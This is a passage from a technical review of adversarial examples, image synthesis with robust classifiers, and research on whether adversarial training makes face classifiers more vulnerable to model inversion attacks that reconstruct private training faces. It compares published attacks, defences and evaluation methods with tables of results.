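| Altered images, t fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time, so the faint changes must have carried information that also holds for ordinary photographs. The last row is the stricter test because, if every altered dog is labeled "cat", any visible dog features the new classifier learns will make it answer "cat" on real dogs and lower its score.

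The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with one ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images, as expected if those designs pick up the same fragile features as the ResNet-50.

### Objections and replies

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of comments and replies published in the online journal Distill in August 2019. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), examined the experiment with random labels. Goh suspected that the small alterations also contained faint traces of robust features, and calculated that these could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. This considerably weakens the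 evidence in the row with random labels. It has less effect on the evidence in the row with fixed labels, because the visible features there point to the wrong answer.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that useful non-robust features are enough to make ordinary classifiers vulnerable, which allows for other causes.

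Another objection was that the new classifier just copies the old one, because the old one's answers supply the labels. According to the reply in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, the experiments also work when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It could be copying features, but the hypothesis predicts that. The reply also notes that Nakkiran's images are labeled with a classifier's answers too, yet do not teach another network to classify.

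Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that the definition is too loose, because a feature can meet it by combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but note that if all non-robust features were of this kind, classifiers trained on the relabelled images would not have worked on ordinary ones.

Even when useful fragile patterns exist, not every network will necessarily learn them, as the replies in *Discussion and Author Responses* acknowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) places more emphasis on the network. It attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and their representations overlap. A small change to the input could then exploit the overlap between features that are each sensible on their own.

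The fragile features may also be partly visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would choose. For most of the images, their guesses were much more accurate than chance.

The explanation of image synthesis depends on only two claims from this account, that ordinary classifiers respond strongly to changes people overlook and that adversarial training suppresses this response. Whether the overlooked patterns are real regularities or accidents of training matters more when asking if adversarial training must reduce accuracy.

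### One robust classifier for several image tasks

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to generate pictures. For a class y, they fitted a Gaussian to the pixels of its training images, drew a starting image x₀ from it, and solved

minimise loss(x, y) subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

with projected gradient descent. The same computation on an ordinary network is a targeted attack. Here, with a limit loose enough for visible changes, it produced recognisable animals and objects at 224 × 224 pixels. They added no smoothness penalty or generator, but the Gaussian did supply some prior knowledge, since its samples have the typical colours and coarse layout of the class.

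With small changes to the formula, they applied the method to other tasks:

- **Inpainting.** To fill a hole in a photograph, they added a penalty on changes outside the hole and raised the score of the photograph's class. When the result differed from the original, it still tended to look plausible.
- **Translation.** They trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras and raised the "zebra" score of a horse photograph, which added stripes. They did the same with apples and oranges and with summer and winter scenes. One classifier, trained to resist changes under the maximum norm, altered the background instead of the animal.
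- **Super-resolution.** They enlarged a small image and raised its class score while keeping it close to the enlarged version. The results looked sharper than bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images, but were only slightly closer to the true photographs: 21.53 against 21.30 on a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy.

The inpainting failures matter for model inversion because they show that a robust classifier can fill in convincing details that were not in the original image.

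In 2019, when the leading generator was a GAN called BigGAN, Santurkar and colleagues reached an Inception Score of 259.0 on ImageNet, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN and 331.9 for real training images. This score is higher when a standard classifier labels the pictures confidently and the labels are varied. On the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, they did much worse than BigGAN, at 36.0 against 7.4. Their explanation was that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks, so the classifier that computes the Inception Score is likely to be overconfident about them. The same problem affects the models used to evaluate model inversion.

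The network behind these ImageNet pictures classified only 45% of images correctly. *MAGIC* (2022) tries to reduce this loss of accuracy with a "quasi-robust" classifier, which is trained against smaller perturbations, keeps high accuracy and can still guide synthesis. It also mentions work that used the invertibility of robust networks to remove noise, transfer artistic style and detect anomalies. These uses, like the first dataset experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, depend on a robust network's internal representation retaining what a person would notice in the image.

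### Perceptually aligned gradients

A classifier has perceptually aligned gradients if its input gradients look to a human like parts of the object being classified. For the class "zebra", the gradient would show something like stripes instead of noise. Adversarial training could produce such gradients because it makes the network robust, or because of some other effect of training on attacked images.

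In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found that aligned gradients also appear with randomised smoothing, which obtains robustness by combining a network's answers over many noisy copies of an image. Robustness therefore seems to matter more than how it is achieved. The result fits Fort and Whitaker's searches, in which averaging the gradient over shifted, noisy copies made the pictures from ordinary CLIP models more coherent.

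Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the converse, whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust, in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained classifiers with an objective that directly promotes aligned gradients, and found significant robustness to attacks across several datasets and network designs. Better alignment came with more robustness, and adding their objective to adversarial training improved robustness further.

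For a linear classifier whose boundary passes midway between two class means, the connection is exact. If 2m is the vector between the means, then

distance from a class mean to the boundary = ‖m‖ × cosine of the angle between the gradient and m

In the two-coordinate example, ‖m‖ is about 1.005. An angle of 83° gives the distance of 0.125 found earlier, and an angle of 24° gives 0.92. Turning the gradient towards the other class and moving the boundary away from a typical image are the same operation. A deep network's gradient varies with the input, so it may be aligned at the training images but not at every input an attacker might reach. The experiments of Ganz and colleagues are therefore needed to establish the link for real networks. Their training objective may also smooth the network in other ways, so the experiments do not prove that the protection comes from the gradient's resemblance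 to something a person recognises.

More robustness does not always bring better perceptual alignment. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes changes that stay on the data manifold, the set of realistic images, from changes that leave it. If a classifier responds to on-manifold changes but ignores off-manifold ones, its gradient must point towards other realistic images. Training against very large perturbations eventually suppresses the response to both, because a network that must ignore changes as large as the difference between two classes can no longer tell those classes apart.

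The experiments fit this reasoning. The study compared classifiers' input gradients with separate estimates of the gradient of log p(x), the direction towards more common images. The two were most similar at intermediate levels of robustness. This similarity is only a proxy for what people see, but pictures of the gradients gave the same impression. The gradients of weakly robust and excessively robust networks did not look like parts of objects. The excessively robust networks also lost accuracy on small ImageNet pictures.

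### Class scores as an unnormalised density

The similarity to log p(x) has a possible explanation in the classifier's own outputs. In 2019, Grathwohl and colleagues proposed reading any softmax classifier as an energy-based model, which assigns each image a number called its energy and treats low-energy images as more probable. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, restate the derivation. Write f_y(x) for the score of class y before the softmax, and define

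p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z for real images, but a search does not need it, because a constant has no gradient. Summing over the classes gives the probability of the image alone:

log p(x) = log(sum over k of exp(f_k(x))) − log Z

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives back the usual softmax, and Z cancels, as *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) also notes. One set of scores thus supplies both terms of Bayes' rule:

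gradient of f_y(x) = gradient of log p(x) + gradient of log p(y | x)

On this reading, maximizing the raw class score already includes a prior, while maximizing the log-probability does not. This would be another reason the two losses behave differently in synthesis and model inversion.

Ordinary training does not determine the prior, so the prior may be a poor one. In the two-coordinate example, suppose Alice's score is x₁ + 40x₂ and Bob's is the negative of that. Alice's score then has no maximum, and a search that keeps raising it goes off to infinity. Subtracting x₁²/2 + 200x₂² from both scores leaves every prediction the same, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, but Alice's score now peaks at her mean, (1, 0.1). The two versions have the same cross-entropy, although only the second is useful for generating Alice.

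Grathwohl and colleagues' joint energy-based model (JEM) adds log p(x) to the training objective to train the density as well. Each training update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model generates with about 20 steps of Langevin sampling. At the optimum, the real and generated images have the same distribution, so the two changes cancel out. In practice, the training is unstable.

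Adversarial training also generates images with the current network and then trains on them. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) uses this similarity to explain why robust classifiers can generate. A simplified calculation, separate from that work, gives an idea of the mechanism. Take two classes, let p be the probability of the correct one, and suppose that a training step of size η changes the scores directly. Then log p(x), apart from the constant, changes by about

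η × (2p − 1) × (1 − p)

This change is negative when p is below one half. So when an attack succeeds, the next training step makes the attacked image less probable under the model, much as JEM does with its generated images. The change is positive for images that the network already classifies correctly.

But this is a side effect, because the adversarial loss, like ordinary cross-entropy, stays the same if one adds the same amount to every class score, and so does not require p(x) to be right. Yin, Li and Rohde (2022), in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, avoided this by training a network to distinguish real images from adversarially altered ones. Because the network chooses between only two answers, real or not, its output serves as the energy. They found that the network learns the support of the data (the region where real images lie) but not how common each image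 is within it.

### One network as robust classifier and generator

Yin, Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of adversarial training in a method called DAT, which starts from an adversarially trained classifier and trains it further with two losses. The first is the usual adversarial loss for classification. The second trains the network to distinguish real images from unrelated photographs that gradient steps have moved towards lower energy. After training, similar gradient steps, guided by a chosen class, turn unrelated photographs into new pictures.

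The robust accuracy figures come from tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with changes to each image limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. The comparison below includes EGC, a diffusion-based hybrid. It also includes three dedicated generators, which do not classify: the diffusion model EDM, Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model, and VAR, which builds an image in successive stages.

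| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained classifier | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | EGC | 95.9% | Not given | 3.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | EDM | None | None | 1.79 |
| ImageNet | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
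| ImageNet | DAT, ResNet-50 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ImageNet | DAT, ConvNeXt-Large | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |
| ImageNet | EGC | 78.90% | 13.56% | 6.05 |
| ImageNet | Guided diffusion | None | None | 4.59 |
| ImageNet | VAR, largest version | None | None | 1.73 |

The ConvNeXt-Large network generates better pictures than guided diffusion did in 2021, with about a third as many parameters, though the best dedicated generators still have lower FIDs. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with DAT has an FID two thirds lower than an adversarially trained classifier of the same design, with almost the same standard and robust accuracy. Training for robust classification alone had left much of the network's generative ability undeveloped, as one would expect if the classification loss does not determine p(x).

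Doubling the number of search steps during training from 15 to 30 improved the ResNet-50's images, lowering FID from 6.87 to 5.28, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 61.31% to 55.96%. ConvNeXt-Large's gain in robustness should be read with caution because its robust accuracy before DAT, 33.38%, was measured against small changes under the Euclidean norm, while its original training had prepared it for small changes under the maximum norm.

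The starting photographs could also account for some of the quality. The results list an FID of 44.46 for the original ConvNeXt-Large with zero search steps, which appears to be the score of the unaltered photographs. DAT's search achieves a much better score, so the photographs do not account for most of the quality. DAT can also start from random noise, and Yin, Zhang and colleagues call the resulting generation quality reasonable. Since the network learns only the support, it still cannot produce common and rare pictures in the right proportions.

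They also measured how realistic existing photographs look after a targeted attack. At about 89% confidence in the new class, the altered CIFAR-10 photographs had a lower (better) FID with DAT, 25.53, than with an earlier robust classifier, 43.18, and DAT needed only half the allowed distance. A user can therefore use the network to see, fairly realistically, what would have to change for a photograph to get another label.

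In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead add a term that lowers the energy of adversarial images to match that of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, their method reached a clean accuracy of 90.39%, a robust accuracy of 66.30% and an FID of 27.42. They tested against changes bounded in the maximum norm, so the robust accuracy is not comparable with DAT's. In the same comparison, a dedicated robust classifier trained with a million extra images from a diffusion model reached a clean accuracy of 91.12% and a robust accuracy of 63.35%.

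When Jiang and colleagues trained a version of their method with only the robust classification loss, FID was 173.53 and training collapsed in the 41st epoch. Adding the new term lowered FID to 42.57, and also adding an explicit term for log p(x) lowered it to 39.67. This again suggests that robust classification alone is a weak way to learn a density. However, a classifier's FID depends heavily on how images are generated from it, as well as on the network itself. Jiang and colleagues report that another robust classifier had an FID of 30.74 with one way of choosing starting images and 177.92 with another.

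### Robust guidance for diffusion models

Robust classifiers can also guide diffusion models. With weak guidance, Dhariwal and Nichol's ordinary classifier gave fairly high probabilities to images that did not show the intended class. Faint patterns should be less likely to make a robust classifier do this.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) applies this by adversarially training a classifier that takes the current denoising step into account. In the paper's examples, the robust classifier led to better images than an ordinary one when the random seed and class were the same.

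A robust classifier can also help explain a network that is not robust. Yin, Zhang and colleagues describe DVCE, a method that uses a diffusion model to alter a photograph until the network under study classifies it differently. That network's own gradient would tend to add noise, so DVCE uses the gradient of a separate robust classifier, projected onto a cone around the first gradient to limit how far it can depart from the direction that affects the network under study. The visible details come partly from the diffusion model and the robust classifier, which makes it harder to tell what the original network has learned.

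Generative models can also help produce robust classifiers. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal features of existing diffusion models, which were left unchanged. The classifiers were meaningfully robust on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without full adversarial training, although the best adversarially trained networks were more accurate both with and without an attack.

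## Whether robustness costs privacy

Adversarial training turns a classifier's input gradient towards features that people can see. An attacker trying to reconstruct a person's face from the classifier follows the same gradient, so training it to resist adversarial examples could also make it easier to invert. Likewise, a network that relies on patterns people overlook should reveal less. But a clearer reconstruction may not look more like the person, so the evidence depends partly on how researchers judge the reconstructions.

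### An early test on CIFAR-10

Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, tested the prediction on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. A VGG16 and a wide ResNet had ordinary training, and a second wide ResNet had adversarial training.

Mejia and colleagues' simplest attack started from a plain grey image and took gradient steps to raise the raw score of one class. With the ordinary networks, this produced sharp lines, checkerboards and repeated fragments of the class, while the robust network gave clearer pictures of a single animal or vehicle. The ordinary wide ResNet classified the image as a bird within 3 steps, while the robust one took 1,136. They concluded that, for the ordinary network, almost any starting image has an adversarial example close by, so the search can reach the bird class without producing a picture of a bird.

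The second attack optimised a small version of the picture and enlarged it in stages, which suppresses fine patterns. This improved the pictures from the ordinary networks but made little difference to those from the robust one. The third attack trained a GAN whose generator also had to satisfy the target model. Against the ordinary networks, the generator soon learned to add a little noise that fooled the target model, so its pictures mostly reflected the CIFAR-10 validation images used to train the GAN.

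Most of this evidence is visual. For a numerical measure, Mejia and colleagues used the target model's features to find the training image most similar to each reconstruction, and measured the distance between the two images' pixel values. The average was 82.4 for the robust network, 97.1 for the ordinary wide ResNet and 132.5 for VGG16. These averages are not strictly comparable, because the comparison images were selected using each network's own features.

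The breadth of the classes also weakens a claim about privacy. "Bird" covers thousands of photographs of different birds, so a recognisable reconstructed bird shows what the network has learned about birds in general, which is the aim of image synthesis. Mejia and colleagues wrote of extracting training data but acknowledged that they needed better measures to distinguish a particular training image from a trend in the class. Logos on planes and advertisements on trucks, which are specific to particular photographs, came out as blurred lines.

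### How a generator filters the gradient

Current attacks search among the outputs of a face generator, which already excludes most noise. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) worked out how the generator affects the gradient.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current face, x = G(z). Let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how each pixel changes with each number in the latent code z. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀg. A step of size η therefore changes the image by approximately

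−η JJᵀg

Each column of J is a direction in which the generator can change the image. The columns span the tangent space, the set of small changes that keep the image among those the generator can produce. Any part of g at right angles to this space disappears, so a faint pattern that would fool the classifier does not affect the search if the generator cannot produce it.

To measure how much of the gradient remains, Peng and colleagues defined an alignment score:

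alignment = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖

where P projects the gradient onto the tangent space. The score is 1 if the generator can follow the whole gradient. A random direction scores about √(k/d) for a code of k numbers and an image of d pixel values, or about 0.06 for a code of 512 numbers and an image of 150,528. Ordinary classifiers scored only slightly above the random level, and their scores stayed low even as confidence in the target person rose during the attack.

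Peng and colleagues then proposed that a classifier is easier to invert when its gradients align better with this space. They fine-tuned a FaceNet classifier with an extra term that rewarded alignment, using the decoder of a pretrained image model to estimate the tangent space at each training photograph:

| Classifier | Alignment on training data | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
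| Original | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| Fine-tuned, model A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| Fine-tuned, model B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| Fine-tuned, model C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

Leakage rose by less than three percentage points and then fell well below its starting level. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of test accuracy. Models A and B had also lost accuracy, which by itself should have reduced leakage, so alignment may help the attacker somewhat more than the measured rise indicates. Still, the experiment does not support a simple rule that more alignment means more leakage.

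The earlier example with two coordinates suggests one reason the effect might be small. Suppose a generator can make only the images on the line between Bob's mean and Alice's. The ordinary classifier's gradient has an alignment score of 0.12 with that line, and the robust classifier's has 0.91. Both searches still move towards Alice, because both gradients have a component in her direction and the search can't leave the line. Alignment changes only the share of the gradient that lies along the line, and the attacker can compensate by changing the step size. But a real generator can vary a face in hundreds of ways, so noise in the gradient can also lead the search to a realistic face of the wrong person.

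An attacker can reduce that noise without changing the classifier. Peng and colleagues' method, AlignMI, computes the gradient on 50 altered copies of the current face at each step and uses the average. One version adds random noise to the copies, and the other crops, flips and slightly rotates them. They added each version to PPA, the attack by Struppek and colleagues. Against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, the first version raised attack accuracy from 81.51% to 83.76%, and the second raised it to 93.76%. Across three networks and two datasets, the second version raised accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points and took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long as plain PPA. The target models were the same in each comparison, so plain PPA's weaker results were partly due to the limits of its search.

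### Three tests of the information theory of leakage

Several defences assume that a network leaks private data because its internal features depend too closely on the training images. MID limits the information about the input that passes through a late layer. BiDO penalises statistical dependence between the input and the network's features. TL-DMI trains only the later layers on private data, so that fewer weights can store private information.

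Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, challenged this idea with three experiments. In the first, they measured how strongly the input and the features depended on each other at four depths of a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. They used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the quantity that BiDO penalises, which is larger when the dependence is stronger.

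TL-DMI cut attack accuracy from 88.2% to 19.0% but left HSIC almost unchanged at all four depths. BiDO slightly increased HSIC. Torp and colleagues changed BiDO's settings so that HSIC fell from about 73.7 to below 10 at three of the four depths. Attack accuracy was then 81.5%, compared with 78.0% for standard BiDO.

These results count against HSIC as an explanation, but less strongly against information dependence in general. The modified BiDO left HSIC at 71.8 at the deepest point, so information about faces could still have reached the output. MID did lower HSIC there, from 72.7 to 62.0. Most of the other ResNet-152 values are so close that the measure may be near its maximum and unable to distinguish the networks.

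In the second experiment, Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so a ResNet-152 had to memorise an arbitrary label for each one. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 0.1% on new photographs. PPA failed against this network. Measured in FaceNet's features, the average distance from a reconstruction to the nearest training photograph in the class was 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a network trained on the correct labels.

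Memorisation alone is therefore not enough to make this attack work. However, a shuffled class contains photographs of many people, so a class-based attack has no single face to recover. The network may still store information about individual photographs that another kind of attack could extract.

In the third experiment, they removed 97.8% of the pixels from every training photograph before training. To choose which pixels to keep, they trained a layer that multiplied each pixel by a learned weight, with a penalty that drove most weights to zero. They kept the same pixel positions in every photograph. The network trained on these pixels classified 91.0% of test images correctly, and PPA reached an attack accuracy of 59.2% against it. PPA reached 63.4% against an undefended network that they stopped training early, at a test accuracy of 91.7%. This network is a fairer comparison than the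 fully trained undefended one, against which PPA reached 88.1%, because less accurate networks usually leak less.

The remaining 2.2% of a 224 × 224 image is about 1,100 pixels, as many as in a 33 × 33 thumbnail, and the procedure had chosen them for their usefulness in recognising people. Neighbouring pixels in a face are similar, so a face generator can fill in much of what is missing, which helps explain the result. Torp and colleagues also credit the generator. They use the experiment to criticise privacy guarantees that cover only unbiased estimates of the training data (estimates that are right on average whatever the data are). Under such a guarantee, the deleted pixels count as perfectly safe because they never affected the network, but an attacker who knows what faces look like can make biased estimates.

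### Leakage and resistance to very small changes

Torp and colleagues proposed that the successful defences work by making networks rely more on non-robust features. To test this, they measured the defended networks' robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Almost every network scored 0% when the attack could change each pixel by the usual limit of 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they used smaller limits of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001.

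An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels per colour. The three limits correspond to about 0.64, 0.13 and 0.003 of the step between levels. Rounding an image to whole levels would erase any change within the two smaller limits. "Robustness" here is therefore much weaker than the ability to withstand the attacks that usually concern security researchers. This robustness may still indicate which features a network uses.

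They then fitted a formula for leakage to 18 networks. These were ResNet-152s and ResNet-18s trained on FaceScrub or CelebA, either undefended or with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. If μ is the expected attack accuracy and A(ε) is the accuracy under changes of up to ε, the formula is

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = b₀ + b₁A(0) + b₂A(0.0025) + b₃A(0.0005) + b₄A(0.00001)

The left-hand side keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The fit had a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 would be perfect, and the average error was 4.2 percentage points. Torp and colleagues tried 56 versions of the analysis, with different attacks and statistical assumptions, and found the same relationship. In the main version, a drop of one percentage point in leakage went with a drop of 0.31 points in robust accuracy at the largest of the three limits.

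A formula with five coefficients can fit 18 networks closely without describing a general law. Two of the predictors, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the smallest changes, are also hard to separate, because they were within five percentage points of each other in 15 of the 18 networks. The evidence that ordinary accuracy hardly matters once the formula includes robust accuracy is therefore weak.

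Some individual comparisons also depart from the proposed pattern. A ResNet-18 trained on CelebA with MID leaked less than the undefended network (38.6% against 63.4%) but had higher robust accuracy at the 0.0025 limit (16.8% against 8.4%). As they had expected, Torp and colleagues also found that the relationship did not hold for defences that disrupt the attacker's search.

### Anti-adversarial training

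A correlation among defences does not show that non-robust features cause privacy. Torp and colleagues therefore designed a training method, anti-adversarial training, that encourages a network to use them:

minimise, over the weights, the average of [loss(x, y) + λ · (min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y′))]

Here y is the correct label, y′ is a randomly chosen wrong one, and λ sets the weight of the second term. On the firm's network, the method would find a faint pattern that shifts the network's answer for a photograph of Alice towards "Bob", and then train the network to answer "Bob" when the pattern is present. The first term would still train it to answer "Alice" on the original photograph. Adversarial training would teach the network to answer "Alice" in both cases. Training on the second term resembles the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on slightly altered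 images with apparently wrong labels.

Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152s on FaceScrub, randomly assigning five to the new method and five to ordinary training. Average attack accuracy was 84% for the ordinary networks and 6.5% for those trained with the new method. The network in their main comparison kept a test accuracy of about 94%, so a general loss of accuracy cannot explain the difference. Increasing the new term's weight, λ, did not steadily reduce leakage. Attack accuracy was 9.9% at λ = 0.01, 4.9% at 0.06 and 7.1% at 0.15.

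That network became far less robust. Its accuracy fell to 11.9% when an attacker could change each pixel by at most about one four-hundredth of a brightness level, the smallest limit tested. Rounding the camera's images to whole brightness levels would remove changes that small, but an attacker could use slightly larger ones.

The new training term very likely caused the drop in attack accuracy, because assignment was random, but how it did so is less certain. The term may stop the network from using visible facial features, as Torp and colleagues argue. It also makes the scores change very steeply, which could make the attacker's search fail even if the network still uses some of those features. Researchers need attacks designed for the defended network to tell these explanations apart.

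### Attacks adapted to the defence

This problem arose earlier in research on adversarial examples. Some defences seemed to work only because the usual attack could not use their gradients, and attacks adapted to those defences then succeeded. Smith and colleagues applied the same test to model inversion by changing two settings of PPA while keeping the target models and the face generator the same.

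One change raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.05. The other replaced the hyperbolic loss with cross-entropy, using either the usual target of 100% for the chosen person or a slightly higher one. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to Alice's raw score is p − q, where p is the network's probability for Alice and q is the target. With q ≈ 1.05, the derivative approaches −0.05 rather than zero as p approaches 1, so the search keeps refining a face that the network already classifies as Alice.

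The next table gives results for ResNet-152s trained on FaceScrub. "Strongest attack" is the highest attack accuracy among standard PPA and the two adapted versions. The NegLS defence makes the network overconfident so that the attacker's gradients become less useful. Trap-MID plants a hidden trigger pattern for each label to divert the attacker's search. MixUp, which is not a privacy defence, trains on blends of two photographs and their labels.

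| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.0005 | Standard PPA | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 78.4% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 0.0% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 0.0% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| MixUp | 78.9% | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 0.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Across both datasets, measured leakage rose for 25 of 26 ResNet-152s. It could not have fallen, because the strongest attack is at least as strong as the standard one. Some of the increases were tiny, but the large ones are still serious. NegLS's developers had tested it against a higher learning rate and against cross-entropy, but not against both together.

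The undefended network also leaked more, so a fair comparison uses the same set of attacks on both networks. On that comparison, NegLS still reduced leakage, from 96.9% to 69.2%, though by much less than in the original figures. Anti-adversarial training withstood both changes, so its privacy is less likely to be explained by a simple failure of the search. Averaging the gradient over altered copies, as AlignMI does, would be a useful further test because the network's scores change so abruptly.

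The new settings do not improve every attack. When Smith and colleagues applied them to IF-GMI, which optimises a generator's intermediate features as well as its latent code, leakage rose for only 3 of 13 networks. The rise was again clearest for NegLS, where attack accuracy went from 8.7% to 53.2%, but against the undefended network the new settings lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 90.8% or less. An evaluator therefore has to tune each attack to each defence, because no fixed list of settings can establish that a defence works.

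### When the evaluation model is robust too

Adversarially trained networks are the most direct test of the original prediction, and the formula predicted that they would leak far more than they appeared to under standard PPA. Smith and colleagues suspected that the evaluation model was causing this discrepancy. An ordinary evaluation model can recognise people partly by non-robust features, so it may fail to recognise a good likeness that contains only the visible ones. They adversarially trained a second evaluation model and used both to evaluate the same reconstructions.

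As mentioned earlier, the change raised the measured leakage of one robust network from 43.0% to 90.1%. For the undefended network, it lowered the figure from 82.3% to 46.3%. With the strongest of the three attacks for each measure, the ResNet-152s trained on FaceScrub compare as follows:

| | Undefended | Adversarially trained, ε = 0.01 | Adversarially trained, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 94.3% | 92.8% | 89.1% |
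| Attack accuracy, ordinary evaluation model | 96.9% | 84.2% | 63.2% |
| Attack accuracy, robust evaluation model | 76.4% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| FaceNet distance to the nearest photograph of the target (lower is closer) | 0.712 | 0.758 | 0.829 |

Whether adversarial training appears to increase leakage depends on how leakage is measured. Leakage increases when measured with the robust evaluation model but decreases when measured with the ordinary one. Distances in FaceNet's features also suggest a reduction.

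Each of these measures may be biased. Ho and colleagues' argument about similar networks implies that a face that scores well on a robust target is likely to score well on a robust evaluation model too, even if it is not a good likeness. An ordinary evaluation model may likewise favour ordinary targets. FaceNet is also a neural network, so its distances may have a similar bias. Smith and colleagues treat neither of their evaluation models as the truth, and take the disagreement as evidence that the usual measure depends on an arbitrary choice.

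The robust evaluation model correctly classified 93.3% of real FaceScrub photographs, and the ordinary one 96.9%. That gap is far too small to account for the drop from 82.3% to 46.3%. But the drop did not recur on CelebA, where the undefended ResNet-152's figure rose slightly, from 45.9% to 51.8%. The stricter line-up suggested earlier, with reconstructions from both ordinary and robust networks, would test the prediction without relying on another classifier's features.

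### How well robustness predicts leakage

Smith and colleagues applied the published formula, with its coefficients unchanged, to 32 networks outside the original analysis. These included adversarially trained networks, MixUp and the defences that disrupt the attacker's search. The pseudo-R² fell from 0.952 to 0.317. They then refitted the formula to 16 networks of the original four types and tested it on the same 32:

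| Attack | Evaluation model | Pseudo-R², 16 fitted networks | Pseudo-R², 32 other networks | Typical error on the 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPA | Ordinary | 0.818 | 0.598 | 28.1 points |
| Strongest of three | Ordinary | 0.736 | 0.655 | 20.5 points |
| Standard PPA | Robust | 0.730 | 0.701 | 16.4 points |
| Strongest of three | Robust | 0.672 | 0.740 | 15.6 points |

Better attacks and a robust evaluation model improved the predictions for the new networks, but the fit to the original types got worse. Refitting alone had raised the pseudo-R² from 0.317 to 0.598 before either measurement changed.

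Smith and colleagues do not report how accurate a constant guess would be, but their results allow a rough calculation. Guessing the average leakage for all 32 networks would give a typical error of about 19 percentage points with the original measurements and 26 with the final ones. The first formula was therefore worse than a constant guess, despite its pseudo-R² of 0.598, while the last was clearly better. In this kind of regression, pseudo-R² is usually a squared correlation, which can be high when the predictions are in roughly the right order but their values are wrong.

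Eight of the 32 networks were adversarially trained. At the 0.0025 limit, their robust accuracy was between 63% and 89%, while no network used to fit the formula exceeded 29%. The formula is therefore extrapolating when it predicts high leakage for these eight, and the robust evaluation model is the one most likely to give them high leakage scores. Some of the improvement may come from features that this evaluation model shares with the robust targets. Repeating the analysis without the eight networks would show how much.

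The coefficients are also unstable. In the first study, higher accuracy under the smallest perturbations went with more leakage, given the other predictors. In all four later regressions, this coefficient was negative. Such a reversal might be expected when two predictors carry nearly the same information. It makes the estimated privacy loss at each perturbation size unreliable, though it does not rule out a general association.

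The Trap-MID results suggest a more basic limitation. On FaceScrub, the Trap-MID and TL-DMI ResNet-152s have similar ordinary accuracy and almost identical robust accuracy, with both at 0% at the 0.0005 limit. The final formula predicts leakage of 49% for Trap-MID and 46% for TL-DMI, but the measured figures were 65.5% and 33.8%.

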